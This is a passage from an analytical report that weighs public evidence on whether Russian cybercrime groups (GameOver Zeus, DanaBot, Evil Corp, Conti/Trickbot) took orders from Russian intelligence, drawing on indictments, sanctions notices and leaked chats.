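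The main objection to this last explanation is Sandee's statement that Bogachev set up the servers himself and could see everything on them. He might have missed a few odd searches by a paying customer, but it is hard to believe that he missed several years of them. Most likely, he at least knew about the spying. Because the searches targeted named officials, it is somewhat more plausible that they were ordered than that they were purely speculative, but the available records don't show who made the first approach.

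He would have had reason to keep quiet about it within the gang, whose members were mainly Russians and Ukrainians. A Ukrainian willing to rob American companies might still have objected to helping Russia spy on his own country.

### DanaBot's second version

On May 22, 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against 16 people over DanaBot, another banking botnet run from Russia. It had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*. The two main defendants, Aleksandr Stepanov and Artem Kalinkin, are from Novosibirsk in Siberia.

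DanaBot's developers rented it to other criminals for $3,000 to $4,000 a month. Every customer received a control panel whose features included searching a victim's computer for chosen terms, so criminals who rented DanaBot could now look for secrets as well as steal from bank accounts.

Prosecutors allege that the developers also built a second version for spying. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Indictment USA v. Aleksandr Stepanov Danil Khalitov et al* (2022), which was sealed until the announcement, calls it the "Espionage Variant". It targeted military, diplomatic, government and non-governmental organisations. It had its own servers, and the stolen data ended up in Russia. By default, it recorded video of everything a victim did on the computer. It first appeared in January 2021, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

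Users of this version allegedly stole diplomats' login details and everyday correspondence, records of financial transactions by embassy staff, and summaries of one country's dealings with the United States. This is much better evidence than exists for GameOver Zeus, where the public knows what somebody searched for but not what he got.

The separate design is also hard to explain as ordinary crime. A bank thief would have little reason to build a separate set of servers to target diplomats and soldiers, though he might look around a diplomat's computer out of curiosity if he came across one by chance.

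The DanaBot investigators also had better access. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, Peterson (2022), the FBI agent on the case, reports that he used court warrants and requests to foreign authorities to obtain copies of the servers that spread DanaBot, controlled it, stored the stolen data and hid the gang's location. On these servers he found "extensive and deliberate targeting" of government systems. He also found data from the gang's own computers, because some members had infected themselves, either to test the program or by accident. One of these infections helped him identify Kalinkin.

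The developers apparently knew who some of the victims were. On February 10, 2021, one of the conspirators listed the email addresses of diplomats from many governments. The espionage version had already infected several of these diplomats' computers. Prosecutors do not name the conspirator in the indictment, but they attribute to him several forum posts from spring 2019 that Peterson attributes to Kalinkin. If he is Kalinkin, the list came from one of DanaBot's administrators, not an outside customer.

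The same unnamed man had handled government data before. On October 16, 2019, a member of the conspiracy used DanaBot to steal usernames and passwords from several employees of a police department. That day, the man told a fellow conspirator that he had uploaded data about the department. Prosecutors do not report where the data went or whether anybody paid for it. But the gang was evidently obtaining official logins more than a year before the espionage version is said to have appeared, so it would have had something to show a government buyer.

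### The missing customer

The indictment does not identify the people for whom the developers built the second version. Prosecutors call its users "unindicted co-conspirators" and name no Russian agency. The charges include conspiracy, fraud, identity theft, hacking and wiretapping, but not espionage. Lawfare described the second version as designed to spy for the Russian state. That is the most natural explanation of its targets, but prosecutors did not allege it.

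The storage of the stolen data in Russia is weak evidence of state involvement, because the developers lived there. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kalinkin was an IT engineer at the state-owned energy company Gazprom, but this is also weak evidence, since Gazprom employs hundreds of thousands of people.

The espionage version also infected computers in Russia and Belarus. Russian criminals usually avoid victims at home, and Peterson found that nearly all the infected Russian computers in the data he studied seemed to belong to people testing or developing DanaBot. The espionage version's Russian infections may also have been tests. If they were real victims, such as foreign embassies in Moscow or critics of the government, its users were taking a risk that would have made much more sense with official approval. Prosecutors do not identify these victims.

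The official accounts also differ slightly on who did the spying. According to the indictment, the developers created the second version and provided it to others, who stole the data. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote in the 2025 announcement that DanaBot's administrators "operated" it. If they only supplied the program and servers, they were selling a tool, which is not in itself a handoff. They were acting as contractors or resellers if they collected the diplomats' files and passed them to a state. The list of email addresses suggests they did more than supply software, but it doesn't establish who received the files.

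No price for the espionage version is public. A month of DanaBot at the ordinary rent cost less than half as much as the cheapest inbox from i-Soon. A special version with its own servers would presumably have cost more, unless the developers provided it as a favour or under threat.

In March 2022, the month after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a DanaBot user flooded Ukrainian government websites with traffic. The attack shows that the user sided with Russia, but not whether anybody ordered it.

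The charges have not been tested in court, and a trial seemed unlikely when prosecutors announced them, because they believed Stepanov and Kalinkin were in Russia. The DanaBot case is also only a partly independent check on the GameOver Zeus case. Peterson, the agent who swore the statement against Kalinkin, was the FBI's speaker at the 2015 talk on GameOver Zeus, and an investigator who has seen one banking botnet used for spying may be quicker to recognise another. But he was working from different servers, which, unlike the earlier ones, held the stolen files.

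A former Russian hacker told RFE/RL that Russian cybercriminals typically use this arrangement, with one version for crime and another for espionage, to stay out of trouble with the authorities. If he is right, the developers may not have been paid for the espionage version. But he spoke anonymously and was describing a general custom, not anything he had seen inside DanaBot.

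## Government disclosures: Evil Corp and Russian intelligence

Maksim Yakubets began by moving money for Evgeniy Bogachev, the man behind GameOver Zeus. He recruited "money mules", people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. In 2014 he and several others from Bogachev's circle created Dridex, a program that stole bank logins, and formed a Moscow gang called Evil Corp. By 2016 the gang had logins from customers of about 300 banks and other financial institutions in more than 40 countries. The US Treasury estimates that the gang stole at least $100 million with Dridex. In 2017 the gang also moved into ransomware. Yakubets drove a customised Lamborghini with a number plate that translates as "thief", as Rubenfeld (2019) reported in *Russia-Based ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Top Members Charged*.

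American and British officials have accused Yakubets of working for Russian intelligence much more directly than they accused Bogachev. But they have published very little of their evidence, so outsiders have to judge the accusation mostly by its wording and the officials' reasons for making it.

### The American sanctions of 2019

On December 5, 2019, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Evil Corp, Yakubets and 16 other people. It issued its statement alongside the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Decade-Long Series of Hacking and Bank Fraud* (2019), which announced criminal charges against Yakubets.

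The Treasury wrote that Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017. That year he "was tasked to work on projects for the Russian state", including "acquiring confidential documents through cyber-enabled means" and carrying out other hacking operations. As of April 2018, he was "in the process of obtaining a license" from the FSB to work with classified information.

The licence claim is specific, and a half-finished application seems an unlikely thing to invent. But Russian companies also need such a licence for ordinary government contracts that involve state secrets. Yakubets had a job at a Russian engineering company, NIK, which the Treasury later called a "cover" for his crimes, according to The Kyiv Independent. If he already worked there in 2018, he might have wanted the licence for business. Some reports also overstated the claim. RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions, Indicts Hackers With Alleged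 Russian Intelligence Ties* reported that he "may have a license", but the Treasury had described only an application.

The legal grounds for the sanctions appear in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official gazette. The Treasury sanctioned 17 people, but only Yakubets for helping the FSB. It sanctioned the gang itself for stealing money.

The criminal charges are also about theft. Prosecutors accused Yakubets of conspiracy, hacking and fraud against victims including two banks, a school district and a firearm manufacturer. They did not charge him with spying, so a trial might not test the claims about the FSB.

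The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy* blurs this distinction by reporting that the US charged Yakubets with using his access to victims' computers to get documents for the FSB. The accusation was part of the sanctions, and the Treasury did not specify which computers he was to take them from. Yakubets might have searched machines that Dridex had already infected, as somebody did with GameOver Zeus, or broken into new ones that an officer had chosen.

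Prosecutors also thanked Russian law enforcement for helping with the two cases against Yakubets, without naming the agency or giving a date. The alleged crimes went back to 2009, and Recorded Future writes that US and Russian police cooperated on cybercrime in the 2000s but much less by the mid-2010s. The help may therefore have been several years old. Still, one part of the Russian state apparently helped investigate a man who, according to the Treasury, worked for another part.

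### The British paper of 2024

Britain, the United States and Australia jointly announced new sanctions on October 1, 2024. The same day, Britain's National Crime Agency published a short history of the gang, *Evil Corp: Behind the Screens* (2024).

According to the agency, Russia's intelligence services "tasked" Evil Corp before 2019 with hacking attacks and "espionage operations against NATO allies". Yakubets was the gang's main contact with officials, "developing or seeking to develop relationships with FSB, SVR and GRU officials". The agency contrasts this with the typical relationship between Russian criminals and the state, which it describes as "protection, payoffs and racketeering". Western officials also told The Record that the case was exceptional.

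In 2019 the Treasury described orders to Yakubets personally. The British agency goes further, describing orders to the whole gang and adding that the targets were NATO allies. "NATO allies" might mean foreign ministries and armed forces, or might include private companies in NATO countries.

The gang's other members may not have known about the orders. Yakubets carefully limited what each member saw of the business, and he kept details of his work from his wife. He could have told a subordinate to copy a ministry's files without explaining who wanted them. In another case, Karim Baratov hacked mailboxes for an FSB officer without knowing he was working for one.

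It is also unclear why the agency wrote "prior to 2019". The orders may have stopped then, or the agency may have lost its source. Gang members abandoned their online accounts after the sanctions, which would have made them harder to watch, but the sanctions came only in December 2019.

### "Tasked" and "seeking to develop"

The official texts differ in ways that news reports often lost.

| Text | Wording | Meaning |
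|---|---|---|
| US Treasury statement, 2019 | Yakubets "was tasked to work on projects for the Russian state" | The state gave one man work |
| National Crime Agency paper, 2024 | Evil Corp "were tasked by Russian Intelligence Services" | One or more unnamed services gave the gang work |
| The same paper | Yakubets was "developing or seeking to develop relationships" with the FSB, SVR and GRU | He had contacts or wanted them |
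| British Foreign Office announcement, 2024 | He was "developing relationships with the FSB and Russian military intelligence" | He had contacts with two services |

The Foreign Office wording, from the UK Government's *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang*, leaves out the SVR, which may mean that Yakubets had approached that service without much success. Someone "seeking to develop" a relationship may have received no answer. The phrase also suggests that he made some of the approaches himself, although neither government has said who first proposed that he work for the state.

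*US, Australia and the UK Take Action Against Ransomware Group Evil Corp*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, combines the two claims, saying that the gang reportedly worked directly with all three services on espionage and attacks. The British paper doesn't support this, because it doesn't identify which services gave the orders.

An order also does not prove that the gang carried it out. Stars and Stripes reported that the gang had "secretly conducted" the operations, but added that the exact nature of the hacks was unclear. Officials do seem to believe that Yakubets did some of the work, since the Treasury accused him of giving the Russian government "direct assistance". However, neither the Treasury's statement nor the British paper names a victim of the spying, dates a break-in or describes a stolen file, so the governments have published no example of an actual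 handoff.

### The father-in-law

Eduard Benderskiy, Yakubets's father-in-law, was a high-ranking officer in Vympel, a secretive FSB special forces unit. He now runs private security companies and holds no official post. The investigative group Bellingcat has linked him to the 2019 killing of a Chechen exile in Berlin. In the British paper, he is "a key enabler of Evil Corp's state relationships".

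His connection to Yakubets could involve family loyalty, protection or tasking, and the public evidence for each is quite different.

The family tie is the best established. CrowdStrike's *International Authorities Indict, Sanction Additional INDRIK SPIDER Members* (INDRIK SPIDER is the company's name for Evil Corp) dates Benderskiy's known association with the gang to about 2017, when Yakubets married his daughter. Journalists can also check a marriage much more easily than a secret order. But the marriage does not in itself mean that any stolen data reached an intelligence service.

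Yakubets also had contacts of his own. The Treasury's 2024 statement, which Crowdfund Insider's *Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control Sanctions Cybercriminals Evil Corp* (2024) reproduces at length, describes his business dealings from at least 2016, before the wedding, with a former commander of the FSB's special forces center. In 2019 Benderskiy used his connections to set up a business deal that included Yakubets and Dmitry Kozak, a senior member of the government. They expected it to earn tens of millions of dollars a month. If that was realistic, Yakubets stood to gain far more from good relations with officials than from fees like i-Soon's for hacked mailboxes.

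After December 2019, Benderskiy allegedly provided the gang's senior members with security and kept the Russian authorities from pursuing them. Neither government has named an official he spoke to or an investigation he stopped. The gang's freedom is weak evidence of his influence, since other Russian hackers also stay free and, as The Record points out, the FSB has no formal power to investigate crimes committed abroad.

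If Benderskiy did protect the gang, he may have done so to keep his daughter's husband out of prison, not in return for stolen documents. The alleged orders came before 2019 and the protection afterwards, so the protection could have been a reward for past work, but the officials do not make that connection.

Of the three, only tasking shows a state asking for information, and it has the least published support. Benderskiy's role in it is vague. OFAC (2024), the Treasury office that manages sanctions, listed him for acting for the Russian government "directly or indirectly", which could cover many kinds of conduct. Britain listed him on the grounds that he "facilitated" the gang's connections and involvement with the intelligence services, as reproduced in the Government of Jersey's *Annex to Notice Financial Sanctions* (2024). Neither text establishes that he passed on an order.

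Other members also had links to the state. Igor Turashev, who helped run Dridex, entered a programming competition held by the Wagner mercenary group in December 2022, and his company came third. This suggests that he was comfortable associating with Wagner, but entering a public competition is very different from receiving a secret request for a foreign government's files.

### What private researchers can add

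CrowdStrike considers the official claims consistent with its own assessments that Russian intelligence uses criminals in its hacking operations. Its support is useful because it has tracked the gang since 2010, but it is not independent, since the company worked with the National Crime Agency on the case and the agency thanked it in the paper. CrowdStrike also noted that officials gave no further information about the alleged espionage.

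Recorded Future had already placed Yakubets in its strongest category, a direct link to the state, in 2021. It cited a report by the news site Meduza that the gang's hackers came from the families of senior officials and security officers. But it quoted the Treasury on his work for the FSB, so the two are not independent sources for that claim.

Security companies can look for signs of espionage themselves. If they found Evil Corp's tools inside a foreign ministry and saw that the intruders had searched for diplomatic papers but never asked for a ransom, they might reasonably suspect that the gang was working for a state.

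A Dridex infection, the lack of a ransom demand and the theft of confidential files are weak evidence that a break-in served Russian intelligence. Evil Corp rented out parts of the Dridex botnet to other criminals, so an infection does not show who was using it. There may have been no ransom demand because defenders removed the intruders before they could encrypt anything. Extortion crews also steal confidential files. Better evidence would be a list of search terms with no criminal use, or a record of where the files went.

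### The replies

Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, wrote that there was no proof for the 2019 accusations and complained that the Americans had ignored Russian offers of talks on cyber security. Denis Gusev, whom the Treasury accused of handling the gang's money, told BBC Russian, "No need to be familiar with my business!" Neither reply addresses the claim that Yakubets stole documents for the FSB. In 2024 the Russian embassy in London did not respond to requests for comment.

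Antonov was right that the US had published no proof of that claim. But Russia would probably have denied it even if it were true, so his denial is weak evidence against it.

### How to weigh a secret source

Intelligence agencies can draw on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as intercepted messages, seized computers and informants' reports. The National Crime Agency lists its sources as police intelligence, private companies, public material and an assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. But the paper does not match each claim to a source. The sentence about tasking could be based on an officer's written order or on something a gang member told a friend, which would be much weaker evidence.

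The phrase "as of April 2018" is a small clue that the Treasury may have had a message or document from that month. A vague rumour would be less likely to include a date and the stage an application had reached.

A claim is also more convincing if someone could show it to be false. Yahoo's engineers, for instance, could have contradicted what prosecutors wrote about the company's systems. But no foreign ministry can check its records for an Evil Corp break-in without knowing roughly when and where to look. The agencies have a good reason to withhold those details, which might expose an informant or an intercepted phone, but they could give the same reason if their evidence were weak.

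Sanctions also require less proof than a conviction. A British minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has been involved in the conduct, while a prosecutor has to convince a jury. People on the sanctions list can challenge their listing, but a man is unlikely to do so when the United States is offering a $5 million reward for his capture.

The governments also had political reasons to emphasise the Russian state. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the 2024 sanctions to accuse President Putin of building a "corrupt mafia state", and the announcement coincided with an international meeting on ransomware. Publicity can also hurt a gang directly. The National Crime Agency writes that the 2019 measures "bred mistrust and paranoia" among Evil Corp's members.

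However, the Treasury did not need the claim about the FSB to justify the sanctions, because it had already listed Yakubets for his role in Evil Corp. It also made that claim about only one of 17 people. If officials had simply wanted to embarrass Moscow, they could have accused more of them.

The US Treasury had earlier sanctioned Alexsey Belan for theft alone, three months before prosecutors accused him of working for the FSB. This suggests that officials don't always mention an intelligence link when they suspect one, so leaving it out of a sanctions notice is only weak evidence that they don't. Britain's stated grounds for sanctioning Yakubets leave out his alleged intelligence work, but this isn't a sign that the government had changed its mind.

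Official lists can also contain careless mistakes. The British entry gives Yakubets's date of birth as June 10, 1986, while the American one gives May 20, 1987. The British date is the same as Gusev's, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. The mistake doesn't undermine the intelligence.

### What three governments' agreement is worth

The three governments that took part in the 2024 announcement did not investigate separately. According to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), the agency developed the paper with support from the FBI and the Australian Federal Police. The Americans had also worked closely with the British agency on the 2019 sanctions, so the two accusations of tasking may come from the same intelligence.

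The wording of the disclosures shows how closely the governments worked together. The US Treasury and the British agency both write that Benderskiy "leveraged his status and contacts to facilitate" the gang's relations with intelligence officials, a phrase they are unlikely to have chosen independently. Australia sanctioned only Yakubets, Turashev and Yakubets's deputy, and the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions imposed on Russian citizens for cybercrime* (2024) describes the gang's ransomware attacks and the damage they did.

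A hypothetical calculation shows why shared sources matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that Russian intelligence gave Evil Corp orders. Suppose also that an agency is four times as likely to publish that claim if it is true as if it is false.

| Where the three agencies got their information | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three separate sources | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 98% |
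| One source, which the other two did not check | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source, which the other two checked against their own files | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1 | 90% |

The last row is probably closest to what happened. FBI and Australian officers could have objected if their own files contradicted the British draft, so their support is some evidence, but much weaker than two further investigations would be. The 1.5 is a guess at how much each check adds.

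Yakubets therefore probably took orders from the FSB. The Treasury made the claim about him in particular, with dates, and could have sanctioned him without it. Its claim that the whole gang received orders to spy on NATO allies is somewhat less certain, because it is vaguer and any other members involved may not have known whom they were working for. Yakubets may well have delivered documents too, since an officer would have little reason to keep using a hacker who produced nothing, but that is an inference from the alleged orders. The evidence is weakest for ties to the SVR and the GRU, because the British agency did not specify whether he had relationships with them or was only seeking them.

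## Leaked chats: Conti and later gangs

American and British officials have withheld the evidence behind their claims about Evil Corp. But about two years of internal messages from Conti, another Russian ransomware gang, are public, because someone with access to its chat server published them in early 2022. In them, members discuss stolen emails about a Russian opposition leader, requests from unnamed "offices", and their boss's supposed friends in the FSB.

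Chainalysis estimates that Conti took at least $180 million from its victims in 2021. The gang ran much like a software company. According to WIRED's *The Workaday Life of the World’s Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*, the main team had 62 people in mid-2021, and ordinary programmers earned about $1,500 to $2,000 a month. The boss, who called himself Stern, also led Trickbot, an older operation that started in 2016 with a program for stealing passwords. The two groups shared many people and tools.

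### Who leaked the messages

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its "full support" for the Russian government and threatened to attack the infrastructure of Russia's enemies. Within hours it published a milder version, but the first statement had already alienated members who were Ukrainian or opposed the war.

Two days later a new Twitter account, ContiLeaks, began posting links to the gang's internal chats. Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports 393 files in the first batch, which held more than 60,000 messages. More chats and some of the gang's source code followed over the next few days.

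Rapid7 guessed that the leaker was a very senior member or a group of disgruntled affiliates. WIRED later described the leaker as a Ukrainian security researcher who had infiltrated the gang. Alex Holden, whose company had tracked Conti's members for years, told the magazine that he knew the person, who was staying anonymous for safety.

There are good reasons to think the archive is real. In *Conti Leaks*, the security company Trellix compared the server addresses in the chats with its own records of earlier attacks and found a lot of overlap. Many of the servers were still running. The nicknames Stern, Target, Professor and Hof had all appeared in a magazine article about Trickbot before the leak, according to the newsletter Risky Business. The gang also started to dismantle the servers that the leak had exposed, which it probably would not have done if the archive were forged.

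These checks suggest that the archive as a whole is genuine, but they can't verify every line. A leaker with a genuine archive could still delete a conversation or insert a false message, and this leaker openly sided with Ukraine.

On March 4, 2022, a second account, trickleaks, began publishing Trickbot's messages, releasing about 250,000 over two months (Wrieden, 2022, *Who is Trickbot?*). Nobody has publicly identified this leaker. KELA (2022), an Israeli security company, found that the two archives partly overlap. The overlap helps rule out changes by one leaker alone, though both leakers may have copied the same server.

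The second leaker announced "evidence of the FSB's cooperation" with the gang, but *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023), by the security company Nisos, found no direct link to the Russian government in chats from June 2020 to November 2021. A leaker who wanted to embarrass the FSB would surely have highlighted a written order from one of its officers, so his files probably didn't contain one.

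### What is missing from the archives

An order from an intelligence service, or a delivery of stolen data to one, could easily have left no trace in these files. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) warns that some messages are missing and that members encrypted others. Middle managers typically demanded reports from their staff, but outsiders can't read most of these because they went through encrypted chat or services such as a website for self-destructing notes. Since the gang protected even routine reports this way, it is unlikely to have sent a stolen mailbox to an intelligence officer over its ordinary chat server.

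The chats are also hard to translate because they are full of Russian slang and typing mistakes. Forescout, another security company, cautions that automatic translations of them are misleading. In one English version of the conversation about the opposition leader, a hacker who has somebody's email password adds that "she's still valid". He probably means the mailbox, since the Russian word for mail is feminine.

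The members also knew little about parts of their own business. One programmer, Zulas, apparently built much of Trickbot's server software without realising what it was for. When he didn't understand a remark about how famous his project had become, his manager told him it was a system for analysing advertisements. A programmer this misinformed about his own work could also be wrong about who his boss's friends were.

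### The Bellingcat mailbox

The best-known exchange, on April 9, 2021, concerned Bellingcat, the investigative group that had helped the opposition leader Alexei Navalny identify the FSB officers he believed had poisoned him in 2020. The Intercept published a timestamped translation of the messages.

Mango, Conti's general manager, asked a senior colleague called Professor, "are we really interested in such data?" He added, "are we patriots or what?" and typed three closing brackets, which Russians use as a smile. Professor replied, "Of course we are patriots."

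About 18 minutes later, Mango pasted part of a conversation with a hacker called johnyboy77, who had got into the email of somebody at Bellingcat working on Russia and Ukraine. Mango had told him to copy the correspondence, or at least take screenshots, and had asked for specifics. Johnyboy77 answered that he was downloading files and typed "NAVALNI FSB". Professor then asked Mango, "why not just dump the whole thing".

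The timestamps in the two conversations are consistent. Johnyboy77's last message is stamped 21:31:18. The server recorded universal time, three hours behind Moscow, and logged Mango pasting the text at 18:31:25, seven seconds after that message. Mango therefore seems to have been passing on a live conversation, and a forger would have needed some care to make the times match.

The order of the messages matters more. Mango asked whether "we" wanted such data before he had any specifics to show. He may have come across stolen data and been checking whether his superiors had a use for it, or he may have known about a standing request and been checking that this find met it. The published extract begins with "such data" already under discussion, so it doesn't show who raised the subject.

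The name "NAVALNI FSB" is easy to over-interpret. Bellingcat had been investigating the FSB's role in the poisoning of Navalny, so a contributor might well have given her own files that name. In The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*, John Fokker, the head of investigations at Trellix, instead described the hackers as agreeing to save the material in a folder called "Navalny FSB", which would mean they chose the name. The Intercept's translation contains no such agreement. Rapid7 took the exchange as a sign that the FSB provided some of the gang's funding, but the translated messages don't mention money from anyone.

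Johnyboy77 was downloading the files, and Mango, a manager at Conti, also had some of the contributor's encrypted messages, which he couldn't read. In a later message, the chief "is waiting for details" about Navalny, according to *A show of support for Russia's government exposes data*, an analysis by the Brazilian security company ISH. If the chief was Stern, the gang's leader took a personal interest. The published messages don't show him or anyone else passing the files to an officer.

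Some support comes from outside the chats. On February 28, 2022, Christo Grozev, then Bellingcat's executive director, wrote that his organisation had received an anonymous warning the year before. According to the warning, a global crime group "acting on an FSB order" had hacked a Bellingcat contributor and was interested only in the Navalny investigation. Bellingcat had tightened its security as a result.

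The warning makes it much more likely that the break-in happened, but it is weaker evidence that someone ordered it. Dozens of people had access to Conti's chats, including the researcher who later leaked them, so the tipster may have read the same messages and guessed at the rest. The warning also doesn't quite fit the conversation, in which Professor suggests taking everything.

Conti had little ransom to gain from one contributor's mailbox, since Bellingcat is a small organisation of journalists and the gang almost always went after companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Mango and Professor evidently believed that somebody in Russia would want the files, and their joke about patriotism suggests that they had the state in mind. Fokker thought the files might have served as a "get out of jail free card", but added that nobody knew whether a state had guided the hackers.

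### Requests from the "offices"

The Navalny exchange was about one mailbox. Other messages, which Trellix's Russian-speaking analysts translated, concern the American defence industry.

Around mid-July 2020, Conti's members and another ransomware group, Maze, broke into Academi, the private military company once known as Blackwater, along with several related firms. Stern told his subordinates to look mainly for chats, contracts, personal information, emails and accounts. Trellix believes the request came from one of two "offices" for which the gang occasionally did special jobs. Target, one of the managers, later reported to Stern that they had infected more than 30 military companies and some government agencies.

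This is the closest thing in the leaks to tasking. The victim had obvious intelligence value, there was a list of wanted material, and Stern, the boss, had apparently received the request from someone else. He was also much closer to any outside client than the junior members who gossiped about him.

But most of the list would be just as useful to an extortionist. It overlaps with Conti's standard instructions on what to look for in any break-in, and Maze was negotiating inside one of the victims' networks. Target's list of infected agencies included the US Environmental Protection Agency, an unlikely first choice for a Russian spy seeking military secrets. The gang may have infected whatever it could and then noticed that some of the victims were interesting.

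Stern and Professor apparently called the work for the offices "pioneering". The Pioneers were the Soviet children's organisation, whose members did a good deal of unpaid community work, so the word suggests that the gang did these jobs unpaid, as a favour or a duty. This fits Galeotti's account of a state that demands an occasional service from anybody who might be useful.

The members also compared the work to that of Cozy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the SVR. The comparison implies that they saw Cozy Bear as a separate group, but it doesn't establish that the two groups worked together or that the SVR was one of the offices. The chats also include brief remarks about Covid research and a long-term outside partner, but they don't identify an officer or record a delivery.

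Trellix suggests that one of the offices was the FSB's St Petersburg headquarters, the "Big House" at 4 Liteyny Avenue, because Target mentioned that address to Professor. Target also managed the gang's own office space, and in 2020 the gang had talked about opening six offices in St Petersburg, so "office" in these chats often means ordinary workspace. The gang could not have rented space in the Big House, which suggests that Target had the FSB in mind, but the connection between that message and the request about Academi is Trellix's inference.

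None of these conversations shows the gang passing a stolen file to anyone outside it. No outside witness has come forward to support them either, whereas Grozev did so for the chats about the Bellingcat mailbox.

### What the staff believed about Stern

Several members thought their boss, Stern, had friends in the security services. Angelo, who tested and wrote code, told a colleague that Stern was close to the FSB or a similar body and worked for "Pu", presumably President Putin. He thought that without Stern they would all have ended up like the rival gang REvil, some of whose members Russian authorities arrested in January 2022.

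In November 2021 Angelo discussed the same subject with a colleague, Manuel. Angelo described Stern as the gang's link to somebody at the level of an FSB department head. Manuel agreed, and wondered whether the FSB controlled Stern. Neither man claimed to have met an FSB officer or seen a message from one.

Manuel, a senior member of the gang, also believed that Stern had "been doing this since 2000". German police have since identified Stern as a man who was 11 or 12 years old that year. Manuel may have meant the 2000s in general. Otherwise, either the police have the wrong man or Manuel knew surprisingly little about his boss's past.

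Silver, another senior member, described the gang's protection in more detail that month. American authorities had brought two alleged Trickbot members to court, and a colleague was worried because some of the gang's cryptocurrency wallets had stopped working. Silver reassured him that the Russian authorities would excuse them. He expected the Interior Ministry to want a payoff, but said the FSB and the SVR were on the gang's side or neutral.

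This message expresses a belief about bribery and tolerance, and "neutral" would be an odd word for people who gave the gang orders. The manager was also trying to calm a frightened employee. Stern and his deputies had good reason to let such rumours spread, because staff who think the boss can keep them out of prison are more likely to stay.

The chats are better evidence of how the members behaved. They had a ban on Chinese targets and became alarmed whenever they found a Russian company among their victims. KrebsOnSecurity concluded from the leak that Conti was protected from prosecution as long as it left Russian organisations alone. When a member called Skippy planned a holiday abroad in late 2021, Mango warned that he could be arrested there. The members clearly expected to be safe only at home, but the Russian police could have created that expectation just by ignoring them.

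Other remarks are hardly evidence of anything. Target told a tester that he would get a reward in the Kremlin if they had really encrypted an American bank. A week before Russia invaded Ukraine, somebody asked another member whether he was from the FSB, and he replied that he had serious intelligence about activity on the Ukrainian border. Russian troops near the border were in the news every day at the time.

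### A chain of command or a few useful contacts?

The strong interpretation of the leaks is that Conti was an arm of Russian intelligence, whose officers gave tasks to Stern, who passed them to subordinates, and that the stolen files went back to the officers. Trellix leans toward this view. It concluded that the gang had a close relationship with the Russian government "and/or" acted in its interests, but these are very different claims. The Intercept took the weaker view that Conti was an independent criminal business without formal ties to the state, and that Russian intelligence had probably approached some of its members at least once.

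| Evidence | If officers commanded the gang | If its leaders only had contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Special requests from "offices" | These were orders | These were occasional favours |
| Mango asks whether "we" want the Bellingcat data | He is checking it against a known order | He is wondering whether it has any use |
| Conti backs the invasion and retreats within hours | Officers required the first statement and then let the gang soften it | Patriotic members wrote it and others feared for the business |
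| Silver expects to pay the Interior Ministry | The gang's protectors could not restrain a rival agency | The gang bought its safety piece by piece |
| Stern goes into hiding in February 2022 | He feared foreign governments or journalists | He feared exposure, perhaps at home as well |

The Conti gang was full of people who repeated Putin's speeches to each other, so it didn't need an officer to tell it to support the war. Wrieden, however, suggests that Conti may have had to publish its statement of support, since the statement appeared so quickly.

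Stern's disappearance is harder to reconcile with the strong reading. On February 21, 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, a member told the others that there had been "too many leaks" and that the boss had decided to lie low, as CyberScoop's *A look inside Russian cybercrime syndicate TrickBot reveals an organized, potent adversary* reported. The gang had no money for wages. If the FSB had depended on the gang, it would have had good reason to keep it together at that moment.

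The weaker reading fits the messages better. Conti's daily business was extortion, and work for a possible state client takes up a tiny part of the enormous archive. The leaders probably received occasional requests from officials and probably tried to meet them. That would make the gang an occasional contractor with a lot of freedom, somewhere between Maurer's sanctioning and the closer relationship between Belan and the FSB. The strong reading remains possible because the most sensitive conversations would have been the most likely to take place elsewhere.

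### The sanctions and the naming of Stern

On February 9, 2023, almost a year after the leaks, the United States and Britain sanctioned seven alleged members of Trickbot. The U.S. Treasury Department's *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023) called the sanctions Britain's first of this kind. According to Axios' *U.S., U.K. sanction Russian cybercrime gang Trickbot members* (2023), the Treasury wrote that current members were "associated with Russian Intelligence Services" and that the group's aims matched those of the Russian state.

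"Associated with" is vaguer than the Treasury's earlier claim that the FSB had given work to the leader of Evil Corp. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more precise, judging that members of the group "highly likely" had links to the Russian intelligence services and had "likely" received tasking from them. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of 80 to 90 percent, and "likely" means 55 to 75 percent.

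These judgments may be based partly on the chats, which any analyst could download. The two governments also had other sources. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that US Cyber Command was attacking the Trickbot botnet, so American officials had presumably been studying the group for some time. They have not published what they learned.

In September 2023 the two governments sanctioned eleven more people, and the Treasury repeated its claim about the intelligence services, according to Intel 471's *More Alleged Trickbot and Conti Gang Members Sanctioned, Charged* (2023).

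One of the first seven was Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian whom the Treasury called a senior figure in Trickbot and identified by the nickname "Bentley". In May 2025 Germany's federal police named him as Stern, the group's founder and leader. BleepingComputer reported that Interpol had issued a notice for his arrest. An anonymous leaker calling himself GangExposed had already named Kovalev as Stern, according to ITPro. The leaker also identified Professor as a Russian living in Dubai.

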